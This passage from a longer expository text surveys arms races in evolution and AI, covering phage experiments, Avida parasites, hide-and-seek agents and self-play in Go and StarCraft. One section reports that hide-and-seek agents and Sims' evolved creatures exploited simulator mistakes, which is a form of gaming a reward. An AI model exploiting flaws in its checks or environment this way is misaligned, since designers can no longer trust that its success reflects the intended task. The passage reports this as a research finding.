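Gómez and colleagues attribute the difference to how often bacteria and phages meet. In still soil, a bacterium encounters few phages, so broad resistance does it more harm than good. In a shaken flask it may encounter many, so resisting only one type gives little protection. Their computer model supports this explanation, but mixing switched the hosts from fluctuation to an arms race only when infection was unlikely at each encounter. When infection was easier, the arms race occurred with or without mixing.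 The experiment isolates the effect of mixing a little less cleanly than the model does, because the shaken cultures, unlike the compost, were mostly water and got fresh medium about every five days.

A fluctuating food supply can slow an arms race. Harrison and colleagues switched bacterial cultures between rich and poor broth. Resistance to phages evolved most slowly, and covered the narrowest range of phages, when the broth changed at every transfer. In constantly rich broth with phages present, a successful type of bacteria needed about 3.5 transfers to take over the population, while in poor broth no type did so within ten. Frequent switching probably interrupted takeovers before they were complete. Takeovers also happened in rich broth without phages, though they took nearly twice as long, so the spread of a new type in such an experiment is not always a response to phages.

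In nature, encounters are even patchier and many other species are present. Koskella sampled bacteria and phages from the leaves of eight horse chestnut trees over six months. Phages were best at infecting bacteria from their own time or the recent past and worse at infecting those from four months earlier. This is fluctuating selection outside the laboratory, in line with the results from still compost.

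The presence of other species can almost stop an arms race. *Bacteria–phage (co)evolution is constrained in a synthetic community across multiple bacteria–phage pairs* (2025) compared bacteria grown with only their phage to bacteria grown in a mixed community. Only one species, *Ochrobactrum*, coexisted with its phage. When it grew without other bacteria, 54% of the bacteria sampled were resistant to the original phage by week two, and the phages became more infectious over time. In the mixed community, resistance appeared only in week six, in about 4% of the bacteria. Laboratory races between two isolated species may therefore escalate more than races in nature do.

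### Stronger weapons, few new abilities

One pair of species can go through several of the outcomes that Dawkins and Krebs presented as alternative ways for an arms race to end. *P. fluorescens* and Φ2 escalated and then fluctuated. Some newts and snakes probably escalated before the snakes escaped. An observer during the escalation might reasonably have predicted that it would continue.

Even during escalation, most of these races changed the strength or range of an existing trait. Newts became more toxic and snakes more resistant, by up to a thousandfold. Bacteria resisted more phages, and phages infected more bacteria. Resistance lets a snake eat prey that would kill most other predators, though in California resistant snakes also crawl more slowly. This gain is much narrower than the general intelligence that a social arms race is supposed to have given humans.

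A phage called lambda comes closer to evolving a new ability. It normally enters *E. coli* through a surface protein called LamB. When the bacteria evolved to make less LamB, some phages evolved to use another protein, OmpF. The bacteria then evolved changes in OmpF or in other proteins that lambda needs to get its DNA inside. According to Koskella and Brockhurst, an extensive arms race between the two occurs only after the phage can use OmpF. The new ability prolonged the race because new mutations could then help each side.

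Even so, lambda had only evolved a second way into the same bacterium. An arms race is more likely to build general ability if resisting an enemy requires solving new kinds of problem. Experimenters can set up this condition with parasites in Avida, the world of self-copying programs.

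## Digital organisms and their parasites

Each program in Avida has a genome, a list of simple instructions, and reproduces by copying them one at a time. Copying errors act as mutations. Space is limited, so programs that copy themselves quickly tend to leave more descendants. Avida runs all the programs at once by giving each a share of processing time, measured in CPU cycles.

In the experiments with parasites, a program also needs resources to reproduce, and it gets them by performing a logic function. A logic function takes one or two binary digits and returns one digit. NOT turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, AND returns 1 only if both digits are 1, and EQU returns 1 only if the two digits are the same. Avida's instructions include only one such function, NAND, which returns 0 if both digits are 1 and 1 otherwise, so programs have to build the others from it. NOT takes one NAND, because applying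 NAND to a digit and itself reverses the digit. AND takes two, a NAND followed by a NOT.

Researchers measure a function's complexity by the smallest number of NANDs needed to compute it. The nine functions in these experiments range from NOT and NAND, which need one, through AND (two), OR (three) and XOR (four) to EQU, which needs five. Even the shortest program for EQU has nearly 20 instructions that must work together precisely.

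Parasites are also self-copying programs, but they run on a host's processing time. A parasite can infect a host only if both perform at least one of the same functions, much as a phage needs a surface protein that it can attach to. After infection, the parasite takes 80% of the host's CPU cycles. A host can escape by switching to a function that the parasites lack, but it must perform at least one function to get resources.

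### Seventeen populations out of fifty

*Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* (Zaman, Meyer and colleagues, 2014) compared 50 host populations that evolved with parasites and 50 that evolved alone. At the start, all the hosts and parasites could perform only the logic function NOT. Every function earned the same reward, so a complex function brought a host no more resources than a simple one, and it could slow the host's copying. The runs lasted 500,000 time steps, or about 8,000 host generations at the initial rate. The complex function EQU evolved in 17 of the populations with parasites and in none of those without.

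Complexity rose a little even without parasites, though far less than it did with them. Zaman and colleagues explain the small rise with the biologist Stephen Jay Gould's image of a drunkard who staggers at random outside a pub and eventually ends up at the kerb, because the pub wall blocks the other direction. Similarly, hosts that started with NOT could not become any simpler and still reproduce, so random changes could only make them more complex.

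In another set of runs, the experimenters removed the parasites halfway through. The hosts ended up less complex than those that kept their parasites, though still more complex than those that had never had any. Parasites were therefore needed to maintain much of the complexity, as well as to produce it.

Zaman and colleagues also started some populations with hosts and parasites that performed only EQU, the most complex function. Complexity fell at first, because the hosts escaped by switching to simpler functions. It then settled at about the same level as in populations that had started with NOT, and again it was higher with parasites than without. Parasites evidently favour functions that few of them can attack, rather than complex functions as such, and these may be simple if the parasites started with a complex one.

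### Why the hosts did not go in circles

Zaman and colleagues argue that an arms race, by which they mean escalation, is not a sufficient explanation. Nothing in Avida's rules makes a complex function better than a simple one. A host that performs a function is safe from parasites that lack it, whether the function is the simple NOT or the complex EQU. Even the first escape rarely required greater complexity, because the first new function was usually NAND, which is as simple as NOT. Hosts and parasites could have switched back and forth between these two functions forever, like the bacteria and phages whose common types keep changing.

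Zaman and colleagues propose that the parasite population had a "memory" of earlier hosts, meaning that it kept the genes for infecting hosts that used to be common.

A hypothetical example with three functions shows why parasite memory matters. NOT requires one NAND, AND requires two and OR requires three. Suppose hosts always switch to the simplest function that parasites cannot attack, since mutations produce simple functions more easily. Parasites without memory lose their old function whenever they gain a new one, while parasites with memory keep both.

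| Round | Parasites without memory perform | Hosts switch to | Parasites with memory perform | Hosts switch to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | NOT | AND | NOT | AND |
| 2 | AND | NOT | NOT, AND | OR |
| 3 | NOT | AND | NOT, AND, OR | no safe function |

Without memory, the hosts alternate between NOT and AND and never need OR. With memory, they cannot safely return to NOT, so they reach OR by the second round. The example also shows how the process can end, because no unused function is left by the third round.

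In the experiment, individual parasites often performed four or five functions, while most hosts performed only one. Several types of host lived side by side, so a parasite that could infect more of them had an advantage. For each function, Zaman and colleagues measured the share of parasites that could not infect a host performing only that function. As the runs went on, the functions that protected against the largest share of parasites were increasingly the complex ones.

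In rock-paper-scissors, opponent memory leads a player to mix three moves that were available from the start, but in Avida it led to greater complexity because there were harder functions left to discover. Designers of game-playing programs use pools of past opponents for a similar purpose.

### Taking away memory, then response

To test the explanation, Zaman and colleagues ran a "challenge" experiment without evolving populations. They generated mutants of a host until they found one that resisted the current parasite, then generated mutants of the parasite until one could infect the new host, and repeated this for 50 rounds. Each side kept adapting to the other, but with only one host to infect, a parasite gained nothing from keeping its old functions. The hosts became no more complex than those that had evolved without parasites.

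This rules out back-and-forth adaptation alone as the cause. However, using a single mutant removed competition with others of its kind and population diversity, as well as memory. The result is consistent with the memory explanation but does not fully isolate memory as the cause.

Two other experiments kept the parasites diverse but stopped them from responding to the hosts. In one, Zaman and colleagues fixed the mix of parasite genotypes as it stood halfway through an earlier run. In the other, they replayed the changing mix from a whole earlier run. Both treatments produced more complex hosts than evolution without parasites, but less complex hosts than coevolution. Parasite diversity therefore did not account for the full effect of coevolution, even when the mix changed over time.

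The replay result is complicated by the replayed parasites dying out in 30 runs, compared with 12 in the original experiment, which left many hosts without parasites for part of the time. But the frozen parasites died out in only three of 49 runs, and their hosts still did worse than those in the original experiment. Zaman and colleagues conclude that memory works best when parasites keep adjusting to whichever hosts are common.

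### Hosts that change more easily

The hosts also became more evolvable: their mutations were more likely to produce useful variation. Zaman and colleagues tested every possible single-instruction change in the most common host from each population at the end of the run. Changes that replaced one function with another were more than ten times as common in hosts that had evolved with parasites as in hosts that had evolved without them. The difference was smaller but still clear between hosts that performed exactly the same functions.

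When parasites keep attacking common types, host lineages that can switch functions in one step are more likely to survive, even though selection cannot favour a host for changes its descendants might need. More of the old lineages also survived when parasites were present. The last common ancestor of a final population typically lived 3% of the way through the run with parasites, compared with 70% without them.

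Changing environments can also produce this kind of evolvability. Kumawat, Lalejini and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change*, switched Avida populations between two environments that rewarded different functions. When the switch came about every 30 generations, the most common final genotype typically had about 45,800 variants within two mutations that suited the other environment perfectly. In a constant environment, the typical number was one or none.

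Such variants helped populations readapt to conditions they had met before. When the experimenters allowed mutation rates to evolve, the rates rose, which helped populations adapt to entirely new conditions. Zaman and colleagues counted every switch of function, so their result does not show whether the hosts had become better at reaching new functions or at returning to old ones.

### Repeating the experiment elsewhere

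In *Endosymbiotic mutualism can constrain host diversity and evolved complexity*, Kelley, Hillary and colleagues repeated the main comparison in Symbulation, a different system of digital organisms. EQU evolved in 16 of 50 populations with parasites, while hosts without parasites never got beyond the simplest functions. Hosts with helpful partners, which gave them processing time instead of taking it, did not get further either, even though they went through more than three times as many generations as hosts with parasites.

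Each organism in Symbulation could use only one function in its lifetime, so the result did not depend on individual parasites performing several. But Kelley and colleagues recorded the most complex function that a population reached at any time, so this measure does not show that the hosts kept it.

Johnson, Mendoza and colleagues found in *Saved by the Symbiont* that hosts can lose such functions repeatedly. In their experiments, also run in Symbulation, parasites made matching hosts likely to die during periodic environmental stress. When stress was frequent, hosts evolved the hardest functions much more often than when the experimenters killed similar numbers of hosts at random. When stress was rare and matching hosts had a 50% chance of dying, the parasites made no clear difference.

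Some populations moved back and forth between simple and complex functions. In one run, fewer hosts died after they evolved XOR, but the population lost XOR several times. Each time, deaths rose and XOR returned. Johnson and colleagues note that because each organism had only one function, memory existed only in the population. This may have made it easier for hosts to return to simple functions, though the experiment did not compare parasites with and without individual memory.

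*How Turing parasites expand the computational landscape of digital life* (2019) likewise found, in a simpler model, that parasites favoured complex hosts. Complexity occasionally collapsed in the model, which suggests that hosts and parasites have to advance at a similar pace.

Real parasites also provide some evidence. In *Host-parasite coevolution promotes innovation through deformations in fitness landscapes*, Gupta, Zaman and colleagues (2022) studied how the phage lambda evolves to use OmpF, its second way into *E. coli*. The phage did so in three of 12 cultures that began with ordinary bacteria and in none of 12 that began with resistant ones. If the starting bacteria made no difference, all three successes would still fall in the first group about one time in nine.

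Tests of individual mutations give stronger support. In one culture that Gupta and colleagues reconstructed, the first mutation on the way to using OmpF helped the phage only against ordinary bacteria, and the next helped only against resistant ones. The phage therefore had to meet the two kinds of host in the right order to gain the new ability. This mechanism differs from the memory in Avida.

### A fixed list of functions

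Avida's hosts could discover new ways to perform a function, but they could not invent a tenth function that earned resources. *The genotype-phenotype map of an evolving digital organism* (Fortuna, Zaman and colleagues, 2017) examined a space of 10^141 possible genomes that give only 512 (2^9) different outcomes, one for each combination of the nine functions. The 17 populations that evolved EQU had therefore reached the most complex function available.

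Raising such a ceiling, as Channon recommends, is one way to test whether it matters. Acosta and Zaman (2022), in *Ecological Opportunity and Necessity*, varied the number of functions available to Avida populations from four to 20 and ranked the functions by how rarely they had evolved in earlier runs. With parasites, the average rank of the hosts' functions rose as more functions became available. Without parasites, it stayed low when there was only one kind of resource. Parasites therefore led hosts to use the added functions, at least up to 20.

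A longer list of functions also made it easier for hosts to escape their parasites permanently. In the runs with one resource, parasites died out only when there were 16 or 20 functions. Adding more kinds of resource made hosts without parasites more complex and hosts with parasites less complex, but the hosts with parasites were still always more complex than those without.

The result also depends on some functions being harder to find than others. *Architecture of the Genotype-Phenotype Map and the Coevolution of Complexity*, by Kumawat and Zaman, uses a mathematical model to vary how unevenly possible genomes are divided among functions. Parasites raised complexity more when the division was more uneven. If every function were equally easy to find, hosts that escaped parasites by evolving an unused function would be doing something new but no more difficult.

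Hosts can also evolve the harder functions without parasites. In an earlier Avida study that Zaman and colleagues describe, 23 of 50 parasite-free populations evolved EQU when the experimenters gave larger rewards for more complex functions. Kelley and colleagues used a similar reward scale in Symbulation. Every population without parasites then evolved a function that needed at least four NANDs, and parasites died out in 36 of the 50 populations that had them. Parasites can thus take the place of a designer's graded rewards, but in these experiments they did not lead hosts to evolve any function the designer had not listed.

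### Predators and better foragers

None of these experiments tested whether hosts became better at anything besides avoiding parasites. Wagner, Zaman and colleagues (2013), in *Behavioral Strategy Chases Promote the Evolution of Prey Intelligence*, ran that test with predators instead of parasites. Their Avida organisms moved around a grid and had to find food. In some populations, mutations could produce an instruction to attack other organisms, and predators evolved.

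After about 19,500 generations, prey that had evolved with predators based 9.4% of their actions on sensory information, compared with 5.0% for prey that had evolved alone. Adding physical barriers to the grid had no detectable effect. Prey also became harder to catch during periods when their use of information hardly changed. Wagner and colleagues call this a "strategy chase", in which prey move between behaviours of similar complexity instead of making one behaviour ever more elaborate.

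Wagner and colleagues then put the two kinds of prey together in a world without predators. Populations that had evolved with predators won a median of 23.5 of their 30 contests, while the others won seven, even though the others had evolved without predators. The prey with a history of predators also relied more on their senses to find food. When the experimenters stopped both kinds from sensing food, the fitness of these prey fell by about 10%, while the others were barely affected. Wagner and colleagues think parts of the behaviour for sensing and fleeing predators became useful for sensing and approaching food.

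This is a case of transfer, in which skills from one setting improve performance in another. The transfer is modest, because both kinds of prey had always needed to find food and the contests took place in a familiar kind of world. But it is direct evidence that adapting to an opponent can improve an ability that the opponent does not test.

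## Hide-and-seek: six rounds of strategy and counter-strategy

Avida's prey lived on a flat grid and had a short list of instructions. A simulated physical world gives competitors more room for invention, because they can push, block, climb and carry things. In 1994 Karl Sims, in *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, showed creatures made of jointed blocks competing for control of a green cube. Both their bodies and the circuits that moved them had evolved. Two creatures started on opposite sides of the cube, and after eight seconds each received a score based on how far it and its rival were from the cube:

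1 + (rival's distance − own distance)/(sum of the two distances).

A creature could therefore gain by pushing its rival away as well as by reaching the cube. Some creatures pushed their rivals, some covered the cube with their bodies, and others batted it aside with one arm and caught it with the other. In some runs the lead switched between species many times, while in others one species stayed ahead. Most creatures moved the same way whatever their opponent did, so they adapted over generations rather than during a contest.

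In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) used reinforcement learning instead of evolution to train simulated humanoids and four-legged "ants" at games such as sumo wrestling and penalty kicks. Agents gained 1,000 points for a win and lost 1,000 for a defeat, but an agent that cannot yet stand almost never wins. Early in training, agents therefore also earned points for basics such as standing and moving forward, and the researchers gradually withdrew these rewards. Some wrestlers then learned to head-butt their rivals, and a kicker learned to feint, although neither skill earned points in itself. Agents that kept the early rewards throughout training learned less, and the wrestlers among them mostly stood up and moved to the centre of the ring.

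The choice of training opponents made a large difference. Humanoid wrestlers that trained only against the latest version of their opponent won 25% of their matches against wrestlers trained in other ways. Those that faced versions from the more recent half of training won 63%. Humanoids that faced versions from the whole of training won 35%, perhaps because the earliest versions fall over by themselves. For ants, which are hard to topple, using versions from the whole of training worked best.

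Bansal and colleagues also exposed a wrestler to simulated wind, with no opponent present. In the weakest wind, it stayed upright for an average of 372 time steps, compared with 179 for an agent that had only learned to walk. In the strongest, the averages were 123 and 95. The wrestler's skill transferred to a new task, though a similar one, since it had often been pushed in training.

### The arena and the reward

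Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), working at the AI company OpenAI, gave their agents things to build with, which the wrestlers and kickers did not have. In *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, one to three hiders played hide-and-seek against one to three seekers in an arena with two ramps, three to nine movable boxes, and walls and rooms whose layout changed from game to game.

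The agents are balls that can move, grab an object in front of them and lock an object in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it. Agents sense distances all around them, but they see objects and other agents only within a 135-degree cone in front of them, and not through walls.

Each game lasts 240 time steps. During the preparation phase, which takes up the first 96, the seekers cannot move and nobody earns points. After that, each hider gains a point per step if the whole team is out of sight and loses a point if a seeker can see any of them. Seekers get the opposite score. Agents also lose ten points if they stray too far outside the play area.

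No agent earns points for touching, moving or locking an object. Skill with objects could therefore pay only by changing who could see whom.

The agents trained by self-play. Hiders and seekers shared one neural network, but each agent acted on what it could see itself. Agents with separate networks also went through every stage of the race, though they needed more games.

### Six stages

| Stage | Games played so far | New behaviour |
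| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Chasing | from early on | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| 2. Forts | 25 million | Hiders push boxes together or against walls, lock them and hide inside |
| 3. Ramps | 100 million | Seekers drag a ramp to the fort and jump in |
| 4. Ramp defence | 110 million | Hiders first move the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there |
| 5. Box surfing | 380 million | Seekers ride on top of a box to the fort and jump in |
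| 6. Surf defence | later still | Hiders lock all the boxes and ramps before they build |

Baker and colleagues expected the ramp defence to be the last stage because it seemed to leave the seekers with no tools. The next strategy appeared after another 270 million games. Anyone who had stopped the run at 300 million games would have concluded that the race ended after four stages.

To surf, a seeker drags a box next to a locked ramp, climbs the ramp, gets onto the box and rides it to the fort. This works because the movement rules let agents push themselves along even when they are not touching the ground, and an agent that grips the box underneath it moves the box too. A person sitting in a real cart cannot drive it forward by pushing on the front.

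The surf defence was also a surprise. In its account of the work, OpenAI wrote that some of the strategies were ones "we did not know our environment supported". The defence is only partly effective, and the hiders' average reward kept falling after they learned it. Baker and colleagues think this is because teams of one or two often run out of time to lock everything. Teams of two locked 25% more boxes during preparation than a lone hider, and teams of three locked 36% more.

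The sequence looks like escalation, because each new defence includes the earlier ones. Hiders that guard against surfing still lock the ramps and build a fort. Surfing also begins with climbing a ramp, so seekers keep using their older skill and hiders cannot safely stop guarding against it. This may have worked as a kind of memory of past opponents and kept the two sides from cycling through the same strategies. But Baker and colleagues do not report matches between late hiders and early seekers, which would be equivalent to a time-shift test. Their evidence comes from rewards, observations of games and counts of how often agents moved and locked objects.

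### What progress depended on

The agents needed a great deal of experience, in large batches. A batch is the recorded play that the program uses for each adjustment of the network, and the standard batch contained 64,000 stretches of play, each ten time steps long. In a separate test of scale, agents trained with this batch size reached the ramp defence after 132 million games and 34 hours. Halving the batch made little difference to the number of games needed, but agents trained with a quarter or an eighth of the standard size never reached the ramp defence.

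Training also relied on a second network, which estimates how many points an agent can expect from the current position. The agents do not use it when they play. Baker and colleagues gave this network information about the whole arena, including whatever was hidden from the agent. When they limited it to what the agent could see, agents trained with the same amount of computation did not get beyond using ramps.

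Varied arenas also mattered. With random walls and starting positions, all six stages appeared even with only one agent on each side and a fixed number and shape of boxes. Without walls, larger teams reached only four stages. Single agents without walls reached only two, and in some of these runs the hider carried a box as a movable shield instead of building a fort. A shield may have worked well enough in an open space that the hider had less reason to find a better strategy.

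Some small design changes could greatly increase the training needed, such as a different minimum number of long boxes or a rule that only the agent that had locked an object could unlock it. The competition produced its own sequence of challenges, but only after the researchers had found a suitable arena and set of objects and enough computing power.

### Competition compared with curiosity

Competition is not the only way to train agents without choosing their tasks. Another is to reward curiosity, usually by giving an agent points for reaching unfamiliar situations. In the simplest version that Baker and colleagues tried, the reward was

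0.1/√N,

where N is the number of times the agent has been in a given state. An agent earns 0.1 when N is 1 but only 0.01 when N is 100, so it does better to go somewhere new.

The result depended on what counted as a state. When the count included only the positions of the boxes, a single agent learned to find its way around and moved the boxes a lot. When the count also included rotation, speed and other details, the agent moved them much less, because there were so many possible states that it could find new ones without doing anything interesting. A more advanced method, which rewards agents for situations that a second network predicts badly, did only slightly better with the full set of details. The researchers had to decide in advance which details mattered in order to get useful behaviour from curiosity.

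OpenAI adds that the curious agents moved objects around with no apparent purpose, while the hide-and-seek agents did things that people could recognise, such as building shelters. This is an advantage of competition, but the comparison is not quite even, because people chose a game in which walls, ramps and locks affect who wins. That choice gave the hide-and-seek agents much of the direction that the curious agents lacked.

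### Five tests of transfer

Quanta Magazine reported in 2019 that the OpenAI team saw the agents' tool use as a possible route to AI that can solve open-ended problems in the real world. That would require skills that are useful outside the game, which Baker and colleagues tested with five single-agent tasks involving the same kinds of objects and actions. They compared agents that had played hide-and-seek with agents trained on curiosity and agents with no earlier training. For four of the tasks, all three groups then trained on the task itself.

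| Test | What the agent has to do | Result for hide-and-seek agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lock and return | Find a box, lock it and go back to the start | Slightly better than both other groups |
| Sequential lock | Work out the order in which four boxes can be locked, using ramps to move between rooms | Slightly better than both |
| Construction from blueprint | Put boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than both |
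| Object counting | Watch six boxes disappear behind walls and report how many went each way | Slightly worse than curiosity-trained agents |
| Shelter construction | Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final score as untrained agents, but slightly slower to learn |

In the counting test, unlike the others, the researchers froze the trained network and trained only a small added part to read the answer from the network's memory.

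The shelter construction result is the most surprising, because hiders build shelters during the game. Baker and colleagues suggest that the agents' skills were "entangled", meaning the network had learned them as part of playing hide-and-seek and could not easily use them separately. They think the three better results came from reusing what the network had learned about perceiving the arena. Doing better on the other two would have required reusing whole skills, which is harder.

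When agents from each of the six stages were tested, scores on the lock-and-return task rose with every stage, and agents from the last stage did 20% better than agents from the first. On the two building tasks, scores had little to do with the stage. Agents that had only learned to chase and run away did about as well as those that had also learned to build forts and use ramps. Agents from the first stage were very good at the counting test, but later ones lost this ability. The arms race seems to have improved memory and navigation, but there is little sign that it taught agents a general ability to build.

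The agents handled somewhat harder versions of the game much better than different problems involving the same objects. Without further training, they coped with up to six hiders or four ramps, although they had never trained with more than three hiders or two ramps. The hiders' rewards fell only gradually as hiders or ramps were added.

### The limits of the arena

Baker and colleagues think that self-play with simple rules could produce open-ended growth in complexity if the world were rich enough. But they write that the strategy space of their own arena is "inherently bounded and likely will not surpass the six modes presented as is". This is because the seekers have nothing left to use if the hiders have time to lock everything before they build. The arms race would then end, even if both sides kept training.

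Hide-and-seek went further than Avida, which had a fixed list of functions. Its designers specified objects and actions but not strategies, and the agents combined a ramp, a box and the ability to grip into a strategy that nobody had planned. Each stage also changed the skills the agents needed, from running to building, climbing and locking. Most of the races between natural enemies, by contrast, made existing traits stronger or broader.

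The unplanned strategies, including surfing, often relied on mistakes in the simulator. Some hiders ran out of the play area while shielding themselves with boxes, which helps to explain the penalty for leaving it. Tech Monitor describes seekers that ran at a wall with a ramp at the right angle and launched themselves into the air. Packt Hub mentions hiders that removed the ramps from the arena. Sims had already published outtakes in which evolved creatures found "unexpected methods of cheating". Such skills are new and useful in the game, but they would not work on real boxes and ramps.

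Baker and colleagues also produced new behaviour by changing the rules. In one variant, seekers earned points only by collecting food, and hiders lost points whenever they did. During the preparation phase, when the seekers could not move, the hiders pushed them into a corner and walled them in with long boxes. Two hiders pushed while a third followed at a distance and then fetched a box to close the trap. The researchers had expected the hiders to build a large fort around as much of the food as possible.

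In another variant, hiders could eat food only while they were all out of sight, and each piece reappeared somewhere else after a hider ate it. When the food stayed within a small area, the hiders learned to build a fort around that area. When the area was somewhat larger, they ignored the food and built a small fort for themselves. These games show that competition can produce complex behaviour under several sets of rules. But people supplied each new set of rules, so the variants are not evidence that a single race would have continued.

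### Repeating the experiment

In *SRL*, Mei, Fu and colleagues (2023) carried out the closest replication, using the same arena settings, network design and training method as OpenAI. Their agents went through the first four stages, reaching the ramp defence up to five times faster than OpenAI's, mainly because the training software was more efficient. In an arena twice the size, reaching that stage took almost twice as long with the same computing power. This is good evidence that the early stages did not arise by chance, although it is not fully independent, because Yi Wu worked on both studies. Mei and colleagues report no later stages, so they did not confirm box surfing.

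Other researchers have used a simpler arena from the original study, with fixed inner walls, one corner room and one ramp. In OpenAI's own experiments, the race in this arena had four stages rather than six. *AutoDIME* (2022) used a second learning program as a teacher to choose where boxes and ramps started. The agents went through all four stages in the one run shown.

*Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (2023) also found four stages in this arena. In one of its tests, a seeker learns to use a ramp while the hider's policy stays fixed. If the hider already builds forts, the seeker can learn this without an opponent that keeps learning, but in the original experiment the arms race produced the fort-building hider.

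Kamal, Niazi and Afzal (2023), in *Replication of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem*, let the agents fly, which made ramps pointless. They report that hiders learned to build forts after 2.3 million time steps. They compare this with 25 million in the original, but that figure counts games, which amount to about six billion time steps. They also rewarded hiders for closing doors and windows, and made the arena harder in four planned stages. Without those stages, the hiders only learned to run away. The results are therefore better evidence of how a designer can teach fort-building than of whether competition leads to it.

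In the newest version, *AgentGarten* (2026), both players are pretrained AI models that already know a great deal. They see only computer-generated images and act by writing short programs. One hider prepares the arena, and then one seeker takes over. After every round of five games, each side reviews its own play and writes down lessons for the next round. Hiders were building shelters by round four, or about 20 games, and seekers were using ramps to cross walls by round ten, or about 50 games. In the original experiment, these strategies took about 25 million and 100 million games.

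The paper rightly warns against treating these numbers as a direct measure of efficiency. OpenAI's agents started with random networks and had to discover that a box can block a doorway, while a pretrained model has been trained on text about boxes, doors and ramps. That text may have included accounts of the 2019 experiment, which was widely reported. It is also unclear how much the opponent contributed, because the same cycle of practice and note-taking helped in tasks without an opponent. For example, two cars that had to swap ends of a one-lane bridge took 71 seconds in the first round and 41 in the fourth, though each round had only one attempt.

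Most of what the pretrained players still had to learn was how to carry out a plan, which Leibo and colleagues distinguish from choosing one. In one game of *AgentGarten*, a seeker jumped from a ramp and fell short of the wall, so it moved the ramp closer and tried again.

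## Go and StarCraft: self-play, cycles and hidden weaknesses

It is hard to say how good the hide-and-seek agents became because there are no champions to compare them with. Go, chess and the video game StarCraft II have expert human players and strong older programs, so they are better tests of how much skill self-play can produce.

### Learning Go from the rules alone

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international Go titles. AlphaGo had learned partly from records of human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes its successor, AlphaGo Zero, which began with random moves and learned only by playing against itself.

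AlphaGo Zero has one neural network, which takes a board position and gives a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. Before each move, the program uses the network to guide a search through 1,600 simulated continuations. This search usually finds better moves than the network would choose alone. After the games, training adjusts the network to match the moves the search preferred and to predict who won. The improved network makes the next search stronger, so the next games are better.

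After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, it beat that version by 100 games to 0. DeepMind also trained a similar network to predict the moves of human experts. That network predicted them better than AlphaGo Zero did but played much worse.

AlphaGo Zero's openings changed as it trained. Go players study joseki, standard sequences of moves in the corners of the board. After 10 hours, the corner sequence the program played most often included a weak move. After 47 hours, it most often played an invasion that is also common among professionals, but it later switched to a variation that was new to human players. These changes were probably progress rather than cycling, as in rock-paper-scissors, because the program's rating rose smoothly and Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues saw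 no sign of the swings and forgetting that earlier research had led them to expect.

AlphaZero applied the same method to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) report that it overtook the champion chess program Stockfish after four hours of training. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, it won 28 games and drew 72. During training, it discovered the 12 most popular human chess openings and played each frequently at some stage.

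The overview *Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero as the first to show that a program can be both general and strong. The method was general, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so the experiment did not test whether skill at chess helps with Go.

### Forgetting how to beat an old opponent

AlphaGo Zero adopted a new version of its network only if it won 55% of its games against the best version so far. AlphaZero dropped this check and always played against its latest version. Neither kept a pool of old opponents to train against.

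Training an agent only against its latest version is risky in games with a large cyclic part, because the agent gets no practice against strategies that version has abandoned. Further training may then change the parts of the network that dealt with those strategies, and they can work against the agent again.

DeepMind measured this kind of forgetting in StarCraft II, in which players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other's buildings. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) compared training methods by the agent's win rate against the past version that beat it most often. This win rate averaged 46% over training with plain self-play and 71% when half the games were against past versions. The two agents had almost the same Elo rating, 1,519 and 1,540, even though the self-play agent often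 lost to an earlier version of itself.

### When the top player loses to the bottom one

Balduzzi and colleagues proved that a game can be split into a transitive part and a cyclic part, which helps to explain how a rating can miss this. In a purely transitive game, the payoff of a match is the difference between the two players' ratings. In a purely cyclic game, each player's wins and losses average out to zero. One can therefore split a table of results by using each player's average payoff as its rating. The cyclic part is what the differences between ratings leave unexplained.

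Suppose A beats B by 3 points, B beats C by 3, and C beats A by 1. Counting a 0 for each player against itself, the averages are:

- A: (0 + 3 − 1)/3 = 2/3
- B: (−3 + 0 + 3)/3 = 0
- C: (1 − 3 + 0)/3 = −2/3

Subtracting the differences in rating from the results gives the cyclic part:

| Match | Result | Difference in rating | Remainder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A against B | 3 | 2/3 | 7/3 |
| B against C | 3 | 2/3 | 7/3 |
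| C against A | 1 | −4/3 | 7/3 |

The remainder is a pure cycle, in which each player beats the next by 7/3. This margin is larger than any difference in rating, so the top-rated player, A, loses to the bottom-rated one, C.

Suppose a self-play learner starts as C. It moves to B, the best response to C, and then to A, the best response to B. Its rating rises both times. But the best response to A is C, so the next successful round of learning takes it from the highest rating to the lowest.

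### Training against a pool

The simplest remedy is to save every version and train against all of them equally often, a method called fictitious self-play. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the average of the versions approaches a mix that no strategy can beat. In the example, this mix plays A three times in seven, B once and C three times. Although C has the lowest rating, it appears as often as A because it is the only player that beats A.

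A uniform pool can take a long time to expose a strategy's weakness. If the pool starts with one copy each of A, B and C, the best response is A, so the learner adds another A. It keeps adding A until the pool contains six copies of it, when C becomes the better choice. Until then, A has the best average result despite its weakness. In a large game, the learner also wastes many games on old opponents that it always beats.

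Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a more flexible method called policy-space response oracles. It repeats four steps:

1. Play the policies found so far against one another and record the average results in a table.
2. Use the table to choose how often each policy should appear as an opponent. One option is the mix that no policy in the table can beat.
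3. Train a new policy by reinforcement learning against opponents drawn from this mix.
4. Add the new policy to the pool.

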